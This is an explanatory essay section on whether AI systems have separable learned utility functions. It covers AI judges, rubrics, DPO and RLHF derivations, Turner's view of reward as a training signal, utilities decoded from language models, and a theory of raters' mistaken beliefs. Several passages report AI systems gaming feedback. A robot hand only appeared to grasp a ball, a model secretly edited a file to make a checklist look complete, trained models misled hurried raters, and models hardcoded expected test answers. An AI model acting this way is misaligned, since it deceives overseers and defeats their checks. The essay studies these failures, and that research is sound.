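
### Better judges and better policies

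Raychev and colleagues used short stories to test whether reasoning, which makes a judge less like a reward head, also makes it a better source of reward. They trained a 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as better. On new pairs, this judge agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used its labels on other pairs to train smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Answer-only judges learned to output the gold judge's label immediately, while reasoning judges learned through RL that rewarded them for reaching that label.

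Each judge then supplied the preferences for training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online direct preference optimization (DPO). In this method, the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and training raises the probability of the chosen story relative to the other. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the trainer discarded pairs on which the two verdicts canceled out. Training used only the judge's choice, so the size of the log-odds had no effect.

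The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges at every size. But the answer-only judges trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched setups. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison, and the gold judge decided the comparisons. The average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of the time. For a policy of 4 billion parameters, the results were:

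| Judge size (parameters) | Lead of answer-only over reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |

The intervals cover uncertainty in the comparisons but not variation between training runs. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating by the end, losing an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies.

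Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. In a fit across all setups, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Training the judge for longer did not always help. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of human stories doesn't measure how well a judge will score the stories a policy learns to write for it.

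This is good evidence that test accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a judge for training, but weak evidence against reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format. The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so its preferences may have been similar to those of the answer-only judges. A different Qwen model chose the answer-only policies' stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split. In one setup, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's peak began with the same line, and few readers would consider such repetition good writing.

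### Rubrics as pointers in words

A rubric seems to offer a direct solution to the pointers problem. Comparisons don't show whether raters liked an answer for its honesty or its confident tone, but a rubric can list honesty as a criterion. The judge has also learned from an enormous amount of text how people use the word, so it doesn't have to infer the concept from a few thousand choices. And because the judge scores each criterion separately, people can check whether an answer deserved its credit for honesty.

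These are real advantages over an unlabeled score, but a judge's score can fail to measure what the rubric's words mean. Suppose a rubric asks whether an answer is honest about uncertainty, and the judge's features respond mainly to phrases such as "it is possible that". The word "honest" keeps its ordinary meaning, but the score *s*(*c*_k, *x*, *y*) measures hedging, and a policy trained on it will learn to hedge. Matching the score to the word's meaning is the translation that Millidge said a utility function written in human concepts would still need.

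Adding a rubric to the prompt of an answer-only judge can affect the verdict only by changing the hidden state *h*, because the output vectors *v*_A and *v*_B in the log-odds formula stay fixed. The rubric therefore works only through features that the judge has already learned. As with a reward head, asking for honesty can't help if those features don't distinguish an honest answer from a carefully hedged one.

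A rubric can still help a judge make better use of the features it has. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different standards to different pairs of answers, so they had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This led to 16.1% fewer conflicts between verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped, and 11.0% fewer violations of a consistent ranking. Most of the inconsistency remained, and a judge could also consistently apply the wrong concept.

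Developers can define a vague criterion in more detail, but the judge must still interpret the words of the definition unless a program can check the criterion, such as whether an answer states the correct dose. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* separates these two kinds of criteria when training its judge. The training compares values that the judge extracts from the answer when criteria are checkable, and compares the judge's credit with the median from the frontier models when they are fuzzy, so the judge learns to use the words as those models do.

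Different judges may also understand the same word differently. Gupta and Kumar estimated how uncertain each judge's rating of a summary was, and checked whether the judges found the same documents hard to grade. The average correlation between judges was 0.32 to 0.38 for fluency, consistency and relevance, but only 0.10 for coherence. They suggest that model families may represent coherence in different ways, but note that the estimates for coherence also varied less, which alone could lower the correlation.

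Judges can share a misreading, so agreement between them would not establish what a word refers to either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a majority vote of nine judges was right 72% of the time on labeled test sets. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. To find out what a judge's honesty score measures, developers still need cases in which people have decided for themselves which answers are honest.

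## Is the learned utility separate from the system that acts?

The third premise is that developers can identify the learned utility, read it and replace it without changing the rest of the system. A wrapper mind meets this condition by design. Modern systems are harder to classify. For example, a reward model is a separate file of parameters, but deleting it does not change the behavior of the chatbot it helped to train.

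### Three tests of separability

Three questions help to pin down what "separate" means:

1. Does the score have its own parameters?
2. Can developers replace it without retraining the rest of the system?
3. Does changing it change behavior at run time, when the finished system is in use?

A wrapper mind's utility function passes all three tests. Learned scores give mixed results:

| Score | Own parameters? | Replaceable without retraining? | Changes behavior at run time? |
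|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in PPO | Yes | No | No |
| Reward model choosing the best of *n* answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PPO critic | Usually | No | No |
| Value head in game search | Only the head | Partly | Yes |
| AI judge in training | Usually | No | No |
| DPO | No | No | No separate score to change |

In PPO, the reward model and the policy often start as copies of the same language model, but they have separate parameters from then on. If developers swap in a reward model that favors short answers, the finished policy writes exactly as before until they train it again. Replacing a critic or an AI judge also has no effect on the policy until further training, even though a critic sometimes shares a trunk with the policy and a judge is sometimes the policy itself under a different prompt. Developers can easily read and edit a judge's written standard, but their edits change the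 policy only through further training.

In best-of-*n* selection, the policy writes *n* answers, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A new reward model takes effect on the next question, but it can only choose among answers that the policy writes. If the policy gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, 128 samples have a 72% chance of including at least one. If the policy gives that answer once in a million times, the chance is about 1 in 8,000, no matter how highly the reward model would score it.

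The same reward model can therefore pass or fail two of the tests, depending on whether developers use it to train a policy or to select answers.

The value head in a Go program is partly separate from the system that acts. Flipping the sign of its output reverses how the search ranks positions, without retraining. But a new head that rewarded symmetrical patterns instead of winning might need features that the shared trunk doesn't compute, and the policy head would still suggest moves that win at Go. Since the search mostly explores the suggested moves, it would often miss the best ones for the new goal.

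### The best policy for a given reward

To see why DPO fails the tests, it helps to work out which policy RLHF is trying to reach. For a single prompt, let π(*y*) be the policy's probability of writing answer *y*, and let π₀(*y*) be the starting model's, which papers on DPO call the reference policy. RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

J(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

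The solution is the policy

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

*r*(*y*) = β log [π\*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)] + β log Z

Putting this expression into J(π) makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

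The first term doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when π equals π\*.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, A and B, and β is 1:

| | Reference probability | Reward | exp(*r*/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Answer B | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

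The products add up to 1.64, and dividing each by this total gives the new probabilities. The best policy still writes the answer with the lower reward more than half the time, because the starting model gave it a much higher probability. Halving β would raise B's probability to 0.86.

Someone who had the two models but had never seen the reward model could still calculate the difference in reward between A and B. The log ratio of new to old probability is log(0.45/0.1) = 1.5 for B and log(0.55/0.9) = −0.5 for A. Both are 0.5 below the true rewards because they leave out log Z, but the difference between them is 2, which is the true difference in reward.

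### Why DPO needs no reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this calculation into a training method. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores, and log Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels. Developers can therefore take the usual loss for a reward model and put the policy's own log ratios where the scores would be. For a chosen answer *y*_c and a rejected answer *y*_r, the loss is

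−log σ(β log [π(*y*_c) / π₀(*y*_c)] − β log [π(*y*_r) / π₀(*y*_r)])

Developers adjust the policy to reduce this loss on a fixed set of human comparisons. They don't train a reward model, and they don't need to generate new answers from the policy during training.

In the example, suppose 88% of raters prefer B, which is what a reward difference of 2 predicts. Each comparison makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The size of the push is proportional to the probability that the current policy's log ratios assign to the wrong choice. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so that probability is 0.5 for every comparison, and the many votes for B outweigh the few for A. When the policy reaches 0.55 and 0.45, the 88% who chose B each push with a strength of 0.12, and the 12% who chose A each push with a strength of 0.88. The two sides balance, and training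 stops at the same policy that RLHF would have reached with a perfect reward model. (If every rater preferred B, there would be no such balance, and the gap would keep growing for as long as training continued.)

In Rafailov and colleagues' summarization test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. In dialogue, DPO performed about as well as using a reward model to choose the best of 128 answers. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about today's largest systems. But they show that two systems can give about equally good answers when only one of them has a score that developers can replace, so we can't tell from good behavior whether a system has a separate utility function.

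### A reward implied by two policies

Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their paper "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They prove that, under mild assumptions, DPO can represent any reward function this way, apart from the free constant for each prompt. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, also list DPO with RLHF as a method with a learned reward model.

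This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it can mislead people about what is inside the policy, because the implied reward also depends on the reference model. The trained policy in the example writes A with probability 0.55 and B with probability 0.45. If the reference instead writes each half the time, the implied reward for B is 0.2 lower than for A, rather than 2 higher. The implied preference has reversed even though the trained policy hasn't changed. The size of the difference also depends on β, a training setting that nobody can work out from the two models alone. With β at 0.1, the difference for the original pair of policies is 0.2 instead of 2.

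Any two language models with the same vocabulary imply a reward in this way, even if neither came from the other. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) worked out which reward would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored the tokens that both models share. "Freedom" got the highest score, and "Love" got the lowest apart from a formatting mark. Meta did not create Llama by training Gemma on this reward. The implied reward is a useful way to describe how the models differ, but it is not a component of either model.

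Christian and colleagues also found that the raw log ratio is a poor measure because it exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model is likely to use. A junk token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other has a log ratio of 6.9, while a token that goes from 30% to 90% has a log ratio of only 1.1. They fixed this by multiplying each log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which lowers the junk token's score to almost zero and the common token's score to 0.66.

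### Reward as a training signal

DPO is an extreme case because it never creates a separate reward model, but the main objection to the third premise applies even when there is one. Alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward shapes a policy during training, but that the trained policy need not represent or pursue reward. He sees a reward function more as a schedule for reinforcing behavior than as a statement of how good each outcome is.

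Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. At those moments, the robot's network is mostly processing the trash, the bin and its own arm, so training strengthens the computations that lead from seeing trash to putting it away. Later, the robot learns that it could get reward by pressing the button, but its training has not strengthened button pressing. If the robot now has a goal of keeping floors clean, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because the resulting updates might remove that goal.

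Turner argues that selecting for policies that get high reward need not produce a policy that aims at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a program gets reward only for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object, then training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about friends and food and seldom about how many descendants they have.

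The argument gives a convincing reason not to assume that a policy pursues its reward, but it doesn't establish what the policy does pursue. Turner has since revised part of it. He wrote the original with robots in mind, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward before RL begins, so RL could reinforce thoughts about getting reward. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to emerge from ordinary RL without special encouragement. He also doesn't accept cheating on tests as proof of reward-seeking. A model that writes the expected answers into its code instead of solving the problem may be seeking reward or may just have learned to make tests pass.

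The objection is also limited in scope, because Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly and don't use the reward to plan. The writer Gwern argued in reply that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms, and *When is reward ever the optimization target* is a request for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. Separating the training algorithm's target from the policy's target resolves part of the dispute. PPO certainly optimizes for reward, but we can't tell from its formula whether the policy it produces does too.

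Turner agrees that AIXI maximizes reward, and he suspects that whether other systems do depends on how much of their computation is search at run time. This criterion is close to the third test. A policy trained with PPO acts without using the reward model, whereas a planner needs something to score its options before it can choose an action.

### Four words for different things

One commenter made a related complaint about Millidge's argument that capable agents will have learned utility functions. The commenter thinks it conflates several concepts, including reward, value, goals and utility functions. In the commenter's view, goals are parts of an agent's plans, and a utility function is an observer's description, good or bad, of the trade-offs the agent makes.

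On this account, a reward model predicts the reward signal, and an agent can use that prediction for purposes other than getting reward. For example, someone who accurately predicts that they would enjoy candy might decline it because they expect the enjoyment to strengthen a bad habit. The commenter thought that advanced AI systems would probably have something like value estimates and explicit goals, but doubted that they would plan using a single utility function covering every outcome.

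These distinctions are sound, and they rule out treating a reward model as the utility function of whatever policy it trained. But they classify a score by its normal use, and developers can use the same score differently. In best-of-*n* selection, a reward model built to provide training signals scores the options, and its scores determine which one the user sees. A value head does much the same in game search, although it began as a forecast. In both cases, a component computes a number for each option, and the system acts on the highest number or on an average of many of them. The utility function plays the same role in Millidge's planner.

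The counter-reply does not support the premise for ordinary chatbots, which usually write one answer without scoring alternatives. It also implies that the utility function belongs to the combination of policy, scorer and selection rule. The system would therefore lose its utility function if a company stopped using best-of-*n* selection, even if the policy's parameters stayed the same.

### Utilities decoded from language models

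A policy might also develop its own utility function, which nobody designed. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for one in 23 language models. They warn against confusing such a utility function with the reward model, which they say guides the text a model produces but doesn't define the model's own values.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, using both orders and usually repeating each question ten times. To turn the choices into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

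P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this lets choices about some outcomes be noisier than choices about others.

In the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better. Larger models' utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. These utilities meet the first premise better than a reward model's scores do, because they rank states of the world instead of texts.

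Mazeika and colleagues then looked for the utilities inside the models. They gave a model the description of a single outcome and trained a linear probe on its hidden state to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility. In larger models, the probe predicted preferences nearly as accurately as the utilities fitted directly to the choices. The hidden state therefore contained information about which outcomes the model would prefer, even when the model had only one outcome in front of it.

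Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. This is fairly weak evidence, because naming a painting is another way of stating a preference. It shows that models answer two kinds of question similarly when their answers have no consequences.

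### Do the utilities survive a change of task?

The exchange rates drew the most attention. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Mazeika and colleagues checked that utilities stayed stable when they translated the questions, reworded them, relabeled the options or placed them after unrelated software logs. But Mazeika later said in an online discussion that letting models reason before choosing brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

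Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested the effect of writing context, which matters more in practice. They had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these with answers to the bare question. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. If a model valued ten lives in one country the same as one life in another, a shift of that size would change the ten to about 4 or 25. In a separate test on countries, 37% of comparisons between two contexts showed a significant effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least.

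Trhlik and colleagues conclude that these utilities depend on the context in which they are measured and are not fixed properties of a model. That seems right about the exchange rates. It is less clear that the underlying preferences changed, because a person who writes video scripts for other people also chooses what suits the script without changing their own preferences. Either way, a developer who wanted to read a model's utility function would have to choose a context, and a reassuring result in one context would be weak evidence about another.

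### Is a decoded utility one that the model uses?

People show that they value something partly by working for it, and *Do LLMs have desires* points out that a model can't do this when it only chooses between two options. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, gave seven models a chance to work for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, and these predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. Each prompt had two versions, identical except that one named an outcome the model ranked highly and the other named one it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the results without seeing which outcome each prompt had named.

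| Difference between the two prompts | Whose win rate is shown | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high or low | High-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best, or not | With urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful, or no prize | Harmful prize | 40.5% |

The high-ranked prize made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the model to do its best helped in 25 of them, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. The result for harmful prizes suggests that the models didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund, although safety training could explain that effect without any weighing of outcomes.

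This is good evidence against treating the fitted utilities as general motives, because an agent that maximized their expected value would have tried harder for the better prize. The preferences could still be real, since a surgeon may strongly prefer one charity to another and still operate equally well whichever one gets the fee.

A more direct test is to change the decoded utility inside the model and see whether its choices change. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this with preferences between tasks. They had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose which of two tasks to complete, used the choices to fit a utility to each task, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from hidden states. The predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen on new tasks, and at 0.83 and 0.87 on topics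 that were not in the probe's training data.

The probe's weights define a direction in the hidden state. When Gemma read a pair of tasks, the researchers added a small amount of this direction to the hidden states for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma then chose the boosted task about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

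This is the best evidence so far that a decoded utility can control choices, but there are reasons for caution. The same methods produced no comparable effect in Qwen, even though its probe was more accurate. In Gemma, the probe generalized best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23, so the layer where a utility is easiest to read may not be the layer where it most affects choices. Unrelated directions also predicted Gemma's preferences, so this direction isn't the only candidate for a utility function. The direction also separated true statements from false ones, which suggests that it measures something broader than preference between tasks.

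The direction's meaning also depends on the character the model is playing. Harmless tasks had higher probe scores than harmful ones when Gemma acted as an ordinary assistant, but lower scores after a prompt told it to play an evil character. Adding the direction while Gemma answered open-ended questions appeared to make the evil character more evil. A developer who increased this "utility" to make a model more helpful would get the opposite result if the model had taken on such a role.

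Steering can change a model's choices through a direction that the model doesn't normally rely on. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), which studied how models pick a number when any number in a range will do, explains that a successful intervention shows where behavior can be controlled, but not how much of the model's natural behavior this explains. Pushing a car moves it, but cars don't normally move because people push them. To show that Gemma normally uses this direction to decide, researchers would need evidence that ordinary variation along it accounts for the model's ordinary choices.

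When an agent reasons in writing, its decision also depends on the text of that reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted an agent's second-choice action into its reasoning. The agent always switched to that action when the probability of its original choice was below 70%, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. The utility that a probe reads before the reasoning begins may therefore differ from the preference the agent acts on.

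Gemma's preference direction passes the run-time test but fails the other two. It has no parameters of its own because it is a pattern in hidden states that the whole trunk computes. Developers can shift hidden states along it, but they cannot remove it and replace it with another utility. Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's utilities by training Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on new questions. They had to retrain the same network that performs the model's other tasks, with an added penalty to keep its hidden states on ordinary text close to their original values.

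## Do the features refer to what the raters cared about?

Reading and replacing a learned utility function is of limited use if its features measure the wrong things. According to the fourth premise, this is how learned scores fail. But a score can also fail when its features measure the right things and their weights are wrong. A reward model for computer code might penalize security flaws too lightly, or it might penalize only the flaws that a hurried reader would spot. Both models would approve some dangerous programs, but the first needs different weights and the second needs different features.

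### Raters who judge what they see

In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and gave feedback to teach it to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like it was holding the ball, so the raters approved. They wanted the hand to grasp the ball, but their feedback recorded whether they thought it had.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists similar cases from 2024. In two of them, a program stood in for the human rater. In one, the program could not distinguish an agent reaching a diamond, which was good, from an agent reaching a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost. In the other, a language model secretly edited a file so that a checklist appeared complete.

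Wen and co-authors (2024) found the same problem with people who had too little time or expertise to check a model's answers and programs properly. The trained models led these people to think the work was better than it was. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes the change as a shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones that exploit biases in human feedback.

These cases show that feedback can reward appearances, but not which features a reward model learns from such feedback. That depends on what the model can observe and how often the raters are wrong.

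### A theory of raters' beliefs

Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approves of the robot hand, and we know they thought it was holding the ball, we learn that they like grasping, but not whether they like hands in front of balls.

The theory writes the value of everything that happened, called the return, as a weighted sum of features:

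*G*(ξ) = Σ *w*_k · λ_k(ξ)

Here ξ is the full course of events, λ_k(ξ) is how strongly feature *k* was present, and *w*_k is how much the person cares about that feature. The strengths are idealized, because a person may care whether a long proof is correct without being able to check it. The person sees only an observation *o*, and gives the feedback

*F*(*o*) = Σ *w*_k · ε_k(*o*)

where ε_k(*o*) is how strongly they believe feature *k* was present. The weights are the same in both formulas. The robot hand's raters had the right weights and a mistaken belief.

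One of Lang and Forré's examples involves code with a security vulnerability that the rater misses. In a smaller version, suppose a rater gives a weight of 3 to code that works, 1 to code that is simple and −5 to code that is vulnerable, and rates three programs:

| Program | Works | Simple | Vulnerable (rater's belief) | Vulnerable (in fact) | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
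| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knows the rater's beliefs can work out from the feedback that the first two weights are 3 and 1. But the weight on vulnerabilities could be anything, because the rater never thought any of the programs had one. A weight of +5 fits all three ratings as well as the true weight of −5. If a new program works, is simple and has a vulnerability, its true return is 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, but a weight of +5 would give it 9.

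Lang and Forré define the ambiguity as the set of all differences between the true return function and the other return functions that fit the same feedback. We can find it by calculating how the returns are affected by every change to the weights that leaves all the feedback the same. In the example, only the weight on vulnerabilities can change, so another function that fits the feedback can add or subtract any fixed amount for each vulnerable program.

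They call a belief model complete when the ambiguity is zero. If we know nothing about the weights in advance, this happens exactly when the true features of every possible outcome can be written as a combination of feature lists that the rater believed in:

λ(ξ) = Σ *z*_o · ε(*o*)

where the *z*_o are ordinary numbers, which may be negative. Suppose the rater also sees program D, which works, is complicated and has an obvious vulnerability, and gives it −2. The new program's features are then those the rater saw in A, plus those in D, minus those in B. Its return must be 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, which is correct. The rater is still wrong about B, but this does no harm, because the calculation treats B's rating as a rating of safe code.

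Knowing something about the weights in advance can also remove ambiguity. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater sees the grid only from below, so some positions look the same as their mirror images. A reward function could add a point for pressing in one such position and subtract a point for pressing in its mirror image without changing any feedback. But if we know that the rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation, we can rule out such functions, which leaves no ambiguity in this example.

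### What more ratings would teach

An ordinary reward model learns to predict the ratings without any information about what the raters believed. Suppose a reward model takes the programs in the example as input and has accurate features for all three qualities. Fitting the ratings of programs A, B and C gives vulnerabilities a weight of zero, because B has one and still received the 3 points that safe code would get.

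Program D only partly corrects the weight on vulnerabilities. B and D have the same true features but ratings of 3 and −2, and the best least-squares fit gives vulnerabilities a weight of −2.5. This is half the true penalty, because the rater noticed half of the vulnerabilities. A million more ratings with the same rate of mistakes would give the same weight.

If training can change the features, the reward model can fit the ratings better. A feature that detects only the vulnerabilities that raters notice, with a weight of −5, predicts all four ratings exactly. More data of the same kind would therefore favor this feature. The reward model would predict the raters better without getting better at recognizing safe code, much as the AI in Wentworth's genocide example learned to object to news photographs. Ratings from people who had first run a security scanner would help, because a scanner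 can find vulnerabilities that raters would otherwise miss.

The version of the reward model with a weight of −2.5 has the wrong weight on a sound feature. The feature is present in exactly the vulnerable programs, so a developer can fix the score by changing that one number. In the other version, the feature has the wrong referent. It refers only to conspicuous vulnerabilities, so no weight on it can lower the score of program B. The fourth premise describes this second kind of failure.

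Developers could test whether errors come from the features or from the head's weights by freezing the features and retraining only the head on labels they know to be correct. If the errors disappear, even on new kinds of cases, the features were adequate and the weights were wrong. If the errors remain, the final hidden state probably lacks a feature the head needs, at least in a form that a weighted sum can use.

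### Translating between the network's features and the rater's

To use Lang and Forré's method directly, developers would need a list of the features a person cares about, and nobody has one. The theory therefore allows a substitute belief model that covers the person's model, meaning that for every set of weights in the person's model, some set of weights in the substitute gives the same returns and feedback. If the substitute is also complete, any weights that fit the feedback give the correct return for every outcome.

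A linear ontology translation is enough to guarantee coverage. This is a linear map Ψ that turns the substitute's features, written with hats, into the person's:

Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) and Ψ(ε̂(*o*)) = ε(*o*)

The first equation translates what happened, and the second translates what the person believed. Suppose a network has one feature for code that uses input without checking it and another for code that can overrun its memory, while the rater has a single concept of vulnerable code. If no program has both flaws, Ψ can add the two features, and the rater's weight of −5 on vulnerable code becomes a weight of −5 on each feature. Nobody has to find Ψ. If such a map exists, fitting the weights to the feedback is enough.

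The substitute can leave more ambiguity than the person's own model would. If the raters only ever noticed unchecked input, their feedback would determine the weight on vulnerable code in their own terms, but not the network's weight on memory errors.

Lang and Forré suggest using the hidden states of a capable language model as the substitute's features. They take encouragement from sparse autoencoders, a tool that maps a network's hidden states linearly to features that people can interpret. That evidence bears mainly on the first equation. The second also requires a network that represents the situation as the rater mistakenly sees it, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal. They offer three ideas:

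- Choose tasks where the rater lacks information rather than skill, and train the reward model on only what the rater saw. For the robot hand, it would learn from the same video as the raters, and then score new attempts using the hand's full position.
- Prompt the network to think like a typical human evaluator. Its answers might then resemble a person's while its hidden states still represented the truth.
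- Use an earlier version of the network from partway through training, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as people.

Nobody has tested the proposal as a whole, and Lang and Forré present it as preliminary. The theory also makes the strong assumptions that the return is a weighted sum of features and that the rater reports the exact value of *F*(*o*). Comparisons determine *F* only up to an added constant, and the guarantee can then fail if the features' total strength varies from case to case, as it normally does in a language model's hidden states. The learned return function must also be able to read the full course of events, which may be unrealistic in a complex environment.

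The most important assumption for the pointers problem is that λ exists. The theory gives every feature a definite strength in every course of events, so it doesn't cover someone who values the happiness of ghosts. It also always allows a trivial model with a single feature called "goodness", but specifying that model requires already knowing the return function. Lang and Forré explain clearly how a rater's mistaken estimates distort what a machine learns, but they assume an answer to Wentworth's more basic question of what the rater's concepts correspond to.

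### "Love" and "freedom"

A reward model also has features that did not come from the ratings, because it begins as a language model trained to predict text. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for traces of this origin. They used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. This method, which they call exhaustive token search, is certain to find each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

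One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", while the Llama-based model ranked three versions of "freedom" above every version of "love". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

The researchers also compared the ten models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and ideas from Wikipedia. On average, a model's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking, so the two put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two models typically agreed on about 78% of pairs. The visitors ranked the universe first, but the models ranked it 320th on average.

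One difference looks like a case of wrong reference. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. Christian and colleagues offer a plausible but untested explanation, which is that names of minority groups often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If so, a feature that should detect hateful text is responding to mentions of the people whom such text attacks. However, the visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw a picture of each item, which the models did not.

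Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was, this effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. A language model has to represent how common a word is to predict text, but a word's frequency has no bearing on how great the named thing is. The feature for frequency may be accurate, in which case the fault is that the model gives it any weight when scoring.

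### Retraining on identical data

Christian and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between Llama and Gemma more systematically. They gave the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared the ranks of words from two lists compiled by psychologists. One list covers agency (the pursuit of individual goals) and includes "success" and "skills". The other covers communion (relationships with others) and includes "love" and "friends".

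When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The group averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart (effect sizes of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks were normally distributed, a random rank from the group that favored a list would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlapped a lot. The difference was clearer among the highest-scoring words. The top ten answers for Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

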